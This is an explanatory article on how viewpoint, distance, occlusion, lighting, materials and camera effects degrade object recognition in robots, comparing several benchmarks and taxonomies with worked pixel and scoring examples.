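# Conditions that degrade object recognition in robots and other embodied vision systems, and how to benchmark them

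## What does object recognition mean for a machine that moves, and what makes it harder?

Object recognition is the task of naming the objects in an image, or of finding an object that someone has named. An embodied vision system is a machine, such as a household robot or a car, that sees through cameras on its body or in its workspace and acts on what it sees. It must recognise objects from wherever its camera is. A mug that anyone could name on a shop's product page may appear as only a few grey pixels when it is across a dim kitchen and partly hidden by a cereal box. The distance, the poor light and the cereal box are degrading conditions, which are states of the scene, the light or the camera that make recognition harder while the object stays the same.

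Detectors that score well on benchmarks often do poorly on robots, according to *Embodied Active Learning under Limited Annotation and Navigation Budget for Object Detection* (2026), and their errors are a common reason robots fail to find an object or carry out an instruction.

### Tasks and measures

Object recognition covers several tasks. Classification gives a whole image one label, such as "mug". Detection draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around every object that belongs to a list of categories. Segmentation marks which pixels belong to the mug. Grounding locates whatever fits a request in ordinary language, such as "the blue mug left of the kettle", which may match one object, several or none.

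Instance recognition means identifying one particular object, such as my mug rather than any mug. Robots that follow spoken or written instructions are bad at this. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, report that robot models tend to treat "my cup" as "a cup", so they pick more or less at random among lookalikes.

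The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A classifier that names 150 of 200 photographs correctly has an accuracy of 0.75. This is strictly called top-1 accuracy, while top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet, a yearly contest on web photographs that began in 2010, used top-5 accuracy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that each photograph had only one official label, so if a photograph showed a strawberry and an apple, a program could name one of them correctly and still be marked wrong under top-1 accuracy.

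Intersection over union measures how closely a predicted box matches the true one. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. Suppose a mug's true box is 44 pixels wide and 55 tall, and the predicted box is the right size but 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 39 × 55 = 2,145 pixels and together cover 2,695, which gives a score of about 0.80, above the usual pass mark of 0.5. If the mug is four times further away, its box is only 11 by 14 pixels, and the same 5-pixel error lowers the score to 84/224, or about 0.38, so the detection fails.

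Russakovsky and colleagues lowered the pass mark for objects smaller than about 25 × 25 pixels because small errors in a box reduce its overlap score sharply at that size. A box of 20 × 20 pixels around an object of 10 × 10 scores only 0.25, although its error is no larger than a typical human annotator's. Anyone who compares detection of near and far objects should check which pass mark applies, since part of the drop for far objects may come from the scoring rule.

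Evaluating detection also requires counting misses and false alarms. Recall is the share of real objects that the system finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. If a table holds three mugs and a detector reports four, two of which are correct, recall is 2/3 and precision is 1/2.

Grounding benchmarks often mix such measures. *EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has models draw boxes around objects but compares the boxes with hand-corrected outlines. If a mug fills 80% of its box, a perfect box scores 0.8. The best of 89 models, Gemini-3-Pro, averaged about 55 out of 100. That average also includes counting objects and tracing a path across a floor, so the 45 lost points do not all come from failures to recognise objects.

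### What a model does with an image

Many robots run a small dedicated detector because larger models are too slow for the computers on board. But much of the current research concerns two kinds of general model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term VLA only for models that produce the control commands themselves, which excludes a VLM that only picks from a set of ready-made skills.

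Both begin by cutting the image into patches. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. An encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. A second, smaller network converts these tokens into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model processes the image and the question as one sequence. A VLM gives a bounding box by writing out its coordinates.

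A vision-language model (VLM) can be adapted to control a robot with little change. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes each movement with seven numbers, divides the range of each number into 256 bins, and trains a VLM to output bins in place of words. Such a model never has to produce the word "mug". If it is told to pick up a mug and the arm goes to a bowl, the movement alone does not show whether the model mistook the bowl for a mug, misread the instruction or aimed badly.

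OpenVLA takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so larger camera images must be scaled down first. Training at 384 × 384 took three times as long and did not improve performance on the paper's robot tasks. That result is plausible for a mug within reach of the arm, but less so for one across the room, which covers fewer pixels.

### The example camera

A camera with a 640 × 480 pixel image and a 60-degree horizontal field of view has a focal length of 320/tan(30°), or about 554 pixels, because half the image width (320 pixels) covers 30 degrees. An object of width *w* that faces the camera at distance *d* therefore spans about 554·*w*/*d* pixels. The table gives this span for a mug 8 cm wide, before and after shrinking the full image width to 224 pixels.

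| Distance | Mug's width in the camera image | Width after shrinking to 224 | Patches spanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 89 px | 31 px | 2.2 |
| 1 m | 44 px | 16 px | 1.1 |
| 2 m | 22 px | 8 px | 0.6 |
| 4 m | 11 px | 4 px | 0.3 |

Objects tend to fill more of the image in web photographs than in a robot's camera view. In the ImageNet pictures that Russakovsky and colleagues measured, the labelled object filled 35.8% of the image on average. A mug 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall fills 0.8% of the example camera's image at one metre, and would have to stand about 15 cm from the lens to reach the ImageNet average.

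### Why a robot's pictures are different

Recognition is harder for a robot mainly because nobody frames its images. A person photographing a mug walks up to it, centres it and usually picks a side that looks like a mug. A robot's camera records whatever is in front of it, which often doesn't include the target. *Semantic Robot Vision Challenge* (2009), an account of a contest in which robots searched for listed objects, notes that the robot's images rarely contained any of them. Today's VLMs also have trouble when the target is absent. Shan and colleagues found that they counted at a near-human level when one target was present, but did much worse when there were none or several.

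The robot's body also limits where the camera can go. The camera on the four-legged robot in *OA-NBV* (2026) is 0.3 m above the ground, and its height and tilt are linked because both depend on the robot's posture. If this robot stands a metre from a table 75 cm high, and the mug is 30 cm in from the near edge, the lowest line of sight over that edge passes 13.5 cm above the tabletop at the mug's position. The mug is 10 cm tall, so the table hides all of it.

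A camera on the gripper gets close to objects but sees only part of the table at a time. In one episode in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), the bin touched the edge of the image, so the robot may have underestimated the bin's size. *UMIGen* (2025) notes that large objects can also block a wrist camera's view of the workspace around them.

A robot's view of an object changes as the robot moves. *A Dataset for Developing and Benchmarking Active Vision* (2017) compared a detector's confidence in the same object across frames captured by a robot driven through rooms. Even the smallest camera movement changed the confidence, and larger movements tended to change it more. A single confidence score for a mug on a table therefore depends partly on where the robot stopped.

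### A web-to-robot test from 2017

In *Recognizing Objects In-the-wild*, Loghmani, Caputo and Vincze (2017) made an early attempt to measure how much these difficulties impair recognition. They used 153 household objects, three from each of 51 categories, and scattered about 30 at a time around an indoor space. A robot with a 640 × 480 camera patrolled the space in ten sessions on different days. They also gathered about 50,000 web images of the same categories, and used an older set of pictures that showed such objects alone on a table under constant light. They then took five standard networks of the day, all pre-trained on ImageNet, and trained each further on one set at a time.

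| Further training on | Test on | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Web images | Web images | 0.938 |
| Tabletop images | Tabletop images | 0.872 |
| Web images | Robot images | 0.303 |
| Tabletop images | Robot images | 0.281 |
| Robot images | Robot images | 0.476 |

The last row is more informative than the fall from 0.938 to 0.303, because even networks trained on the robot's own pictures got fewer than half right. Networks reached 0.872 on the tabletop set, and viewing conditions probably explain most of the difference, since both sets had few different objects. In the robot's set, with one of the three mugs held back for testing, a network had only two to learn from. Some categories in the tabletop set also had as few as three objects.

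Loghmani and colleagues took the best network, ResNet-50, which had scored 0.388 on the robot images after training on web images, and tested it on three subsets. It scored 0.230 on the smaller half of the images, 0.273 on partly hidden objects and 0.558 on objects with others close by. They concluded that clutter was a secondary problem. The scores partly support this conclusion. Since the smaller half scored 0.230 and the whole set 0.388, the larger half must have averaged about 0.55, so the network did about as well on cluttered images as on large images in general.

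But the subsets contained different objects. Small images disproportionately show batteries and glue sticks, which may be hard to name at any size. Only a paired test, which compares the same scene with and without the condition, could separate the effect of the condition from that of the objects.

These networks are long out of date, so their scores don't show how well current models perform. But *On the Challenges of Open World Recognition under Shifting Visual Domains* (2021) still used the pictures as its hardest and most realistic test.

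### Lost evidence and unfamiliar appearance

A model can misidentify a mug for two reasons. The first is lost evidence, where the image no longer contains enough information for anyone to identify the mug, because a cereal box covers it or it appears too small to make out. The second is unfamiliar appearance, where the information is there but in a form the model has not learned to use, such as a view from directly above.

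Loghmani and colleagues' data hint that some hard images still hold usable evidence, while others have lost much of it. They retrained ResNet-50 on web images they had resized and partly covered with random rectangles. Accuracy on partly hidden objects rose from 0.273 to 0.318, while accuracy on small images barely moved, from 0.230 to 0.240. Annotators had boxed partly hidden objects only if they could still make them out, so those images held usable evidence, at least for a person who could see the whole frame. Small images seem to have lost more of the evidence, but not all of it. The right label was among the network's five best guesses 51% of the time, compared with about 10% for blind guessing among 51 categories.

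How much visual evidence a robot needs depends on what it has to identify. Suppose my mug differs from yours by a 5 mm chip on the rim. In the example camera's image, the chip spans between five and six pixels at half a metre, but little more than one at two metres. The image from two metres may well be good enough to identify the object as a mug but useless for telling whose mug it is.

An object's size in pixels also depends on whether it is measured in the camera's image or in the shrunken copy the model receives. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) describes a large drawing that has to shrink to fit a model's input, which leaves each of its symbols, originally 74 pixels across, only 0.4 of a token wide. A crop from the original can restore the detail lost in shrinking, but enlarging the shrunken picture cannot. The same holds for the mug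 at two metres, which has 22 pixels in the camera's image and 8 in the model's. Shi and colleagues also kept the pixels fixed and let Gemini 3.8 spend more tokens on them. Recall for targets 8 pixels wide rose from 0.44 to 0.71, which shows that the pixels already held information the model had missed with fewer tokens.

The effect of unfamiliar appearance is clearest when the images stay the same and only the training changes. In *Vlaser* (2025), a robot model succeeded in 41.8% of a set of simulated tasks. Extra training on general questions about robots and space raised this to 43.2%, while training on questions about the robot's own views raised it to between 60.8% and 65.1%. The tasks also required grasping and placing objects, so the gain cannot be attributed to recognition alone.

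Experiments on camera position can easily confuse the effect of an unfamiliar viewpoint with the effect of lost visual evidence. *ENACT* (2025) is a benchmark in which VLMs put snapshots of a household task in order, a skill related to naming objects. Raising the simulated camera half a metre above its normal 1.75 m reduced GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 0.13 in one version of the task. *ENACT* lowered the camera by only a quarter of a metre, because the relevant objects would have been out of sight from any lower and the test would have measured lost evidence instead. Wider lenses also reduced accuracy, which *ENACT* attributes to a bias towards human-like views. That interpretation is less secure, because a wider lens also makes every object smaller in an image of fixed size.

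A benchmark is misleading if it doesn't separate pictures that lack the information needed to identify an object from pictures that contain it but are misread by the model. Suppose 30 of 100 pictures of partly hidden mugs show nothing that would identify a mug, and a model gets 63 right, all among the other 70. A score of 63% suggests the model needs much more training, but it missed only seven answerable pictures. More training could improve its score on the other 30 only by teaching it to guess that things on kitchen counters tend to be mugs. Sorting the conditions that degrade recognition and scoring the resulting loss both depend on knowing which pictures a careful person could have answered from the same pixels. For the 30 unanswerable pictures, the robot needs a second look from another viewpoint, and rewarding lucky guesses teaches it to reach for things it has not seen.

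## How have the conditions been sorted into categories?

Researchers have sorted degrading conditions in four main ways. Some list what gives robots trouble in practice. Others start from the physics of how an image forms, from what a robot must do differently when a condition changes, or from a model of the whole vision system and everything in it that could go wrong. The resulting schemes put even familiar conditions in different categories.

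The conditions are easier to compare in a single scene. For example, a robot turning at dusk sees a glass mug half behind a kettle. The mug is transparent and partly hidden. The turn smears the image (motion blur), and the weak light makes sensor noise (random variation in pixel values) more noticeable.

### Factors from robot practice

For *OpenLORIS-Object*, She, Feng and colleagues (2019) used robots with depth cameras, which record distance as well as colour, to film 121 everyday objects in homes, offices and shopping malls. They considered six factors: illumination, occlusion, object size, distance from the camera, camera angle and clutter. Occlusion means that something in front of an object hides part of it. Clutter means other objects or patterns close to the target that interfere with recognising it, whether or not they hide it.

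Qi She and colleagues gave only four factors in their dataset separate levels. They merged object size and distance into one factor, the object's size in pixels, because the two are hard to tell apart in pictures from a moving robot. They represented camera angle by the variety of views within each video.

| Factor | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumination | Strong | Normal | Weak |
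| Occlusion | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Object size in pixels | Over 200 × 200 | 30 × 30 to 200 × 200 | Under 30 × 30 |
| Clutter | Simple | Normal | Complex |

Two of these scales use numbers and two use only words, so another laboratory could not reproduce "weak" light from the table. Strong light counts as the easiest level, so the scale has no level for glare or a washed-out image. The middle size level covers a very wide range. An 8 cm mug, judged by its width in the example camera's image, would be at level 1 only within 22 cm of the lens and would not reach level 3 until about 1.5 m away.

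When She and colleagues varied one factor, they held the other three at level 1. This helps to attribute a change in accuracy to one cause, but it leaves out the combinations of conditions that robots meet. Four factors at three levels allow 81 combinations, and this design covers nine of them: everything at level 1, plus each factor in turn at levels 2 and 3. The design also makes objects fill more of the frame than in the average ImageNet photograph, and far more than in a typical robot's view. The images for light, occlusion and clutter measure 424 × 240 pixels, so an object of more than 200 × 200 pixels fills at least 39% of the frame.

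The experiments tested lifelong learning, in which a network trains on one batch of images after another. Each factor had nine batches, three per level, and the networks started with level 1. After every batch, She and colleagues tested the network on all nine. Across nine learning methods, accuracy was between 40% and 50% on batches the network had not yet trained on, and around 60% over all batches. In their plots of the scores for each factor, which don't list exact values, illumination was the hardest of the four.

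That ranking reflects how well a network handles light that changes from batch to batch, so it doesn't show that dim light lowers a fixed model's accuracy more than occlusion does. Part of the difficulty is also unrelated to levels, because nine of the 36 pairings of an earlier batch with a later one stay within a single level and differ only in the views.

The scheme has no levels for background or deformation, and a contest on a smaller version of the dataset showed that this is a gap. *IROS 2019 Lifelong Robotic Vision Challenge Lifelong Object Recognition Report* (She, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives results for eight finalists. The best reached 99.56% on the regular test images, which came from the same batches as the training images, but no team got above 21.86% on a bonus set with new backgrounds and some deformation. Because the bonus set mixed the two conditions, its scores don't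 show which did more harm.

In OpenLORIS-Object, the glass mug at dusk would be at level 3 for both light and occlusion, and at level 2 for size if seen from a metre away. The dataset contains no pictures with that combination and has no factor for glass, motion blur or noise.

### Types from image formation

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, a benchmark for VLMs, start from physics. They write an image as

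*I* = *F*(*M*, *V*, *L*, *G*)

where *M* is material, *V* viewpoint, *L* lighting and *G* geometry. *F* is not a formula that anyone can evaluate. It stands for the whole process that turns a scene into a picture.

The four factors come from the rendering equation, which James Kajiya published in 1986 and which computer graphics uses to work out how bright a surface looks. The version that Wu and colleagues give is

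*L*ₒ(x, ωₒ) = ∫ *f*ᵣ(x, ωᵢ, ωₒ) · *L*ᵢ(x, ωᵢ) · max(0, ωᵢ · n) dωᵢ

If x is a point on the outside of a ceramic mug, *L*ₒ is the light that leaves x in the direction ωₒ, towards the camera. The integral adds up the contributions of light from every direction ωᵢ in the half-sphere above the surface. *L*ᵢ is the light that arrives from each direction, whether directly from a window or reflected off the kettle.

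The term *f*ᵣ is the surface's reflectance, or how strongly it reflects light from one direction into another. A matte mug scatters light about equally in all directions, while a polished kettle reflects most of it at the mirror angle. The vector n points straight out from the surface. Its dot product with ωᵢ is the cosine of the angle between them, so light hitting the mug head-on counts in full and light arriving at 60 degrees counts half. The "max" sets light from behind the surface to zero.

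Wu and colleagues link *f*ᵣ to material, *L*ᵢ to lighting, ωₒ to viewpoint, and x and n to geometry. They then divide the four factors into 16 types.

| Factor | Types |
|---|---|
| Material | Dark absorptive (the surface soaks up most of the light); low-contrast blend (the target resembles its background); complex texture; transparent; specular confusion (misleading reflections) |
| Viewpoint | Extreme viewpoint (such as from directly above); truncated out-of-frame (the edge of the image cuts the target off); small scale |
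| Lighting | Global overexposure; local overexposure; global underexposure; local underexposure |
| Geometry | Occlusion; non-rigid deformation (bending, folding or squashing); stacked layout; cluttered layout |

These categories overlap partly because the equation multiplies reflectance by incoming light. A matte mug that reflects 80% of the light looks exactly as bright as one that reflects 40% under a lamp twice as strong, so nobody could tell from one dark patch whether the glaze or the lamp caused it. Some types also depend on more than one factor. A white mug in front of white tiles is a "low-contrast blend", which is classed as a material problem, but the problem disappears if the robot moves and sees the mug against a dark cupboard. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that material and lighting are hard to separate in real scenes, as are viewpoint and geometry. They allow several labels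 per example, and their 7,183 examples carry 10,552 type labels, or about 1.5 each.

The physics only loosely supports the 16 types. As written above, the equation covers light reflected off a surface, so it does not describe light that passes through glass, although "transparent" is one of the types. It also leaves out the lens, exposure time and sensor, and Wu and colleagues say it is not a complete camera model.

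The turning robot's view of the mug would get the labels "transparent", "occlusion" and "global underexposure", but none of the 16 types covers camera effects such as motion blur or sensor noise. The omission fits the benchmark's purpose, which was to offer an alternative to artificial corruptions. These are changes computed on the pixels of a finished image, such as the noise and blur in the ImageNet-C test set. But a camera that turns at dusk produces real blur and noise. Wu and colleagues note that their still images do not test robustness over time.

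The types are not graded by severity. "Small scale" has no pixel threshold, and a mug with a tenth of its surface hidden gets the same "occlusion" label as one with only its handle showing.

### Categories from what the robot must cope with

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts conditions by how they change a policy's inputs and required outputs. A policy is any program that turns a robot's observations into actions. The scheme, ★-Gen (pronounced "star-gen"), starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and applies a perturbation, which changes one factor while holding the others fixed.

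A perturbation is visual if it changes the range of images the robot may see at the start of the task. It is semantic if it changes the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently to succeed. A perturbation can be one, two or all three of these, which gives seven categories. Gao and colleagues divide these into 22 narrower groups, called axes.

| Category | Axes | Examples |
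|---|---|---|
| Visual | 4 | Lighting, blur, camera position, partial occlusion, distractors |
| Semantic | 5 | A reworded instruction, or "the orange object" for "carrot" |
| Behavioural | 2 | A heavier or more slippery object that looks the same |
| Visual and behavioural | 5 | Clutter, a higher table, an object in a new position |
| Semantic and behavioural | 4 | "Quickly" added to the instruction, or a new destination |
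| Visual and semantic | 1 | A cup changes colour, and so does the colour word in the instruction |
| All three | 1 | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

A distractor is an object added to a scene but not needed for the task. It belongs to a visual axis if it only changes the image, but it counts as clutter, which is both visual and behavioural, if the arm has to avoid it.

Suppose the base task is to pick up a ceramic mug in plain view by day. Adding a kettle that partly hides the mug is a purely visual change if the arm can still take its usual path. If the arm has to reach around the kettle, the change is also behavioural, even though the camera records the same picture. Dusk and blur both fall under the "image augmentations" axis. A glass mug is harder to classify. Glass changes how the mug looks, which is visual, but an expert might also grip it more gently, which would be a behavioural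 change, and the fragility axis is meant for changes the robot cannot see.

This division is a sensible way to plan tests of a robot arm, because failing to reach around a kettle needs a different fix from failing to see the mug. It is less useful for explaining recognition errors, because it groups weak light, motion blur, a strange camera angle and a half-hidden mug together as "visual", although they degrade the image in different ways.

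Gao and colleagues regard the seven categories as exhaustive for policies that take images and language and produce actions, which is true by construction. But they say in an appendix that people chose the axes and the factors within them subjectively, and that other groupings are possible. They also considered measuring how far each perturbation departs from the base task, but left this out because such distances are hard to define.

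Their experiments give the categories some support. In 885 trials, models that did well on one visual axis tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.02 between axes in different categories. The correlation was only 0.36 among the visual and behavioural axes, and −0.07 among the semantic axes. The trials compared just three models, which is very few for a correlation. The visual changes were to distractors, surface and object colours, and camera position, so the high correlation among visual axes doesn't show that a model which copes with a new camera angle will also cope with dim light or blur.

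### Hazards from a safety checklist

In 2015, *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, applied hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) to computer vision. Safety engineers use this standard method to identify what could go wrong in a system before it does. They divide the system into parts, list the properties of each part, and pair every property with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". Experts then work out what each pair could mean and whether it would cause trouble.

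In one model, vision is a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, interacts with objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. Information can be lost or distorted at every step. The model has seven parts: light sources, the medium, the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. These parts have 52 properties in total, and pairing each property with each of 17 guide words gives 884 combinations.

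For example, "less" applied to exposure means the camera's shutter is open for a shorter time than expected. The sensor then captures less light, and the hazard is that details are lost in the dark. Some pairs had no meaning, while others had several. After a year, the team had 947 entries.

Many of them apply to the turning robot's view of the mug. *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, a copy of the full list with other researchers' annotations, includes a highly transparent object that the algorithm fails to recognise, a partly hidden object whose visible part resembles something else, a light source of unexpected strength, and blur from a camera that rotates too fast. It also lists motion blur as a hazard of keeping the shutter open too long. Closing the shutter too soon can produce a dark image and stronger effects from disturbances that would otherwise average out over time, which would include random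 noise. At dusk, images from a turning robot's camera will have some motion blur and some darkness or noise.

The list also includes combinations of conditions. One is a transparent object in shadow, which is harder to recognise than in good light because whatever is behind it stands out more. Steam from a boiling kettle belongs to the medium, a part of the system for which the other three schemes have no category.

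Zendel and colleagues designed the list to measure what a set of test images leaves out. They tried it on stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching the pictures from two cameras. Six experts judged that 289 of the 947 entries applied, 552 did not, and 106 could not be decided from existing images alone. The researchers then searched three well-known datasets for the 289 hazards. The two Middlebury sets of indoor scenes contained 34 and 57 of them, and the KITTI set of street scenes contained 76, or about 26%.

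The hazards did coincide with errors. For six stereo algorithms, the proportion of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the areas the experts had marked as in the whole image. The figures for KITTI are the least reliable, because reflections, glass and very dark surfaces also interfere with the laser scanner that supplied its correct distances. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) extended the work to nine algorithms and five datasets, and again found that frames with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. This is good evidence that experts can spot what will cause errors in a stereo algorithm, but it doesn't show how much each hazard would impair a VLM's ability to name objects such as mugs.

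By 2023 the checklist had over 1,000 entries, according to Zendel's thesis, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022), from the University of York, also uses guide words to analyse perception in autonomous systems and works through part of the analysis for a road vehicle.

A list this long contains a lot of repetition. Underexposure appears as a consequence of a lamp that is off, an object in shadow, a narrow aperture and a short exposure, and many entries only refer to other entries. The guide words give the direction of a change but not its size. They also describe departures from what the designer expected, so a glass mug is a hazard for a system designed for ceramic mugs but not for one designed for a bar.

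### Coverage, overlap and severity

CV-HAZOP has by far the widest coverage and is the only one of the four schemes that treats the camera itself as something that can fail, though ★-Gen lists blur among its examples. RoboStressBench has the most useful detail on materials, which OpenLORIS-Object omits. The CV-HAZOP list is the best starting point for finding what a test has left out, but its 947 hazards are too many to use as headings in a results table.

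Overlap between categories makes scores harder to compare. Suppose the edge of the image cuts a mug in half. She and colleagues count this as occlusion because only part of the object is in view. Wu and colleagues count it as a viewpoint problem and reserve "occlusion" for a mug with something in front of it. Gao and colleagues list partial occlusion under viewpoint. Two benchmarks could therefore report different losses from "occlusion" because they use the term for different kinds of images.

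All four are weakest on severity. Only OpenLORIS-Object has severity levels, and only its levels for occlusion and size are defined by numbers. A benchmark could instead measure each condition, for example by recording the percentage of the object hidden, the object's width in pixels, the light falling on it in lux, or the length of the blur in pixels. It could then report how accuracy falls as the condition gets worse, and other laboratories could repeat the test.

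None of the schemes separates conditions that remove visual evidence from conditions that make an object look unfamiliar. For example, "occlusion" covers both a mug whose handle and rim are still visible and a mug almost completely hidden behind a kettle.

The table below lists the category each scheme gives to each condition, with a dash where a scheme has none. The last column sorts the conditions into three groups by source: the camera's position relative to the object, the things around the object, or the light, materials and camera. Deformation belongs to none of these groups because it changes the object itself.

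| Condition | OpenLORIS-Object | RoboStressBench | ★-Gen | CV-HAZOP | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual angle | Varied views, no levels | Viewpoint | Visual: viewpoint | Camera optics and mechanics | Viewpoint, distance and cropping |
| Distance | Size in pixels | Viewpoint: small scale | Visual: viewpoint | Camera optics and mechanics | Viewpoint, distance and cropping |
| Cropping by the image edge | Occlusion | Viewpoint: truncated | Visual: viewpoint | Camera optics and mechanics | Viewpoint, distance and cropping |
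| Something in front of the object | Occlusion | Geometry: occlusion | Visual, or visual and behavioural | Several objects | Occlusion and clutter |
| Clutter | Clutter | Geometry: cluttered or stacked layout | Visual, or visual and behavioural | Several objects | Occlusion and clutter |
| Too little light | Illumination | Lighting: underexposure | Visual: image augmentations | Light sources | Light, materials and camera |
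| Too much light | – | Lighting: overexposure | Visual: image augmentations | Light sources | Light, materials and camera |
| Glass or shiny surfaces | – | Material | Visual: task object | Single object | Light, materials and camera |
| Steam or fog | – | – | – | Medium | Light, materials and camera |
| Motion blur | – | – | Visual: image augmentations | Camera optics, mechanics and electronics | Light, materials and camera |
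| Sensor noise | – | – | – | Camera electronics | Light, materials and camera |
| Deformation | – | Geometry: non-rigid deformation | Visual and behavioural | Single object | None |

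## Why do unusual viewpoints, distance and cropping cause errors?

A mug with its handle turned away from the camera looks like a tumbler. From directly below, it looks like a disc with a stub on one side. A person can work out what it is, but few training photographs show mugs from this angle. From across a large room, the mug covers only a few pixels.

Unusual viewpoints, distance and cropping can hide the parts that identify an object or leave it with too few pixels, both of which remove evidence from the image. They can also produce a view that is rare in the training data, which makes the object unfamiliar to the model without removing evidence.

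Rotation makes some objects much harder to recognize, while others are less affected. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) looked at rotated objects that people misnamed after a brief glimpse. In many of these pictures, the object's long axis pointed towards the viewer, as when a corkscrew or a violin is seen end-on. In others, the rotation hid a distinctive part, such as the face of a watch.

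Some views are rare in image datasets because people choose what to photograph. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Strike (with) a Pose* that ImageNet's pictures reflect their photographers' preferences, so they show plenty of school buses from the front and hardly any upside down. The classifier they tested performed far better on ball-like objects in random poses than on vehicles, which makes sense because a ball looks much the same from every angle.

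### When an object is smaller than a patch

A VLM's encoder divides an image into square patches, typically 14 × 14 or 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a single token. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders with both patch sizes and inputs between 224 and 512 pixels wide.

In the example camera's image, the mug spans about 44 pixels at one metre but only 11 at four metres, less than one patch even if the model receives the image at full size. The table shows how many patches the mug spans when software shrinks the full width of the image to fit various encoders.

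| Input width and patch size | Patches at 1 m | Patches at 4 m | Distance at which the mug spans one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 px, 14 px patches | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 m |
| 384 px, 14 px patches | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 m |
| 512 px, 16 px patches | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 m |
| 640 px (no shrinking), 14 px patches | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 m |

At four metres and full size, the mug is 11 pixels wide and 14 tall, so it fits inside one 14-pixel patch only if it lines up almost perfectly. If its position is random, it straddles four patches about 80% of the time, and each of those patches also contains some wall or countertop.

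One patch is not a hard limit, because the encoder uses every pixel inside it, and extra tokens helped Gemini in Shi and colleagues' test. But accuracy still falls as objects get smaller. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 VLMs named objects from 90 classes at different sizes, positions and orientations. Reliability fell steadily as the objects shrank to a threshold size, and stayed at its minimum below that size.

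The models in that test are now old, and most did so badly that their scores are a poor guide to performance on easier pictures. When position varied, 17 of the 21 models named fewer than 10% of the objects correctly, and the best, GPT-4o, managed 31.5%. The robustness score is also misleading because a model that is consistently wrong can score highly. Phi3-Vision scored 100 for robustness to orientation while naming 1.8% of the objects correctly.

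### Turning 3D objects at random

Alcorn and colleagues rendered their test pictures from 3D models so they could turn an object without changing its surroundings. They bought about 100 models and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles and ten were street objects such as traffic lights. As a check, they first rendered the objects from ordinary angles. Inception-v3, a standard classifier at the time, classified 83% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's own photographs, so the artificial look of the renderings was not much of an obstacle.

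They then rotated each object randomly about all three axes and placed it at random positions in front of the camera, against a plain background. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of the pictures. Rotating an object by as little as 8 degrees from a pose the model had classified correctly could cause an error.

The 3.09% figure is often quoted as the effect of rotation, but it also includes the effects of distance and cropping. The random positions changed the object's distance from the camera, and parts of the object could be cropped because only its centre had to stay in the frame. Most of the correct answers were for objects close to the camera. Changing one thing at a time, starting from poses the classifier had already got right, separates these effects better. A new random angle of forward or backward tilt caused an error 83% of the time, and a new random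 distance did so 81% of the time.

Alcorn and colleagues tested whether other models shared these failures, using 1,350 pictures of each object that Inception-v3 had misnamed with high confidence. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, failed on 75.5% of the pictures of the 13 objects it had categories for.

The AlexNet figure is limited evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also failed on 99.67% of random poses not selected for difficulty. Better evidence is that 27.7% of ResNet-50's errors were the same wrong label that Inception-v3 had given, out of 1,000 possible labels.

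Training on the difficult poses helped mainly with the objects in the training set. AlexNet's error rate fell to 6.7% on new poses of those 30 objects, but only to 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes. With only one school bus to learn from, the network seems to have learned the features of that bus rather than those of school buses in general. More data might still fix the problem, because 30 objects is a tiny training set.

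### Photographs taken to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes from unusual views. The instructions specified one of 50 rotations, one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of four rooms. A box drawn over the phone's camera view showed how to hold the object, and workers got within about 20 degrees of the requested pose. The dataset has 50,000 photographs of objects from 313 household classes, including mugs. Most objects are near the centre of the frame and in plain view.

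Six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet across the 113 classes the datasets share. Seven people scored about 95%, so most of the photographs contained enough information to identify the object. The photographs that people consistently got wrong mainly showed unusual examples of a class or views that hid too much of the object.

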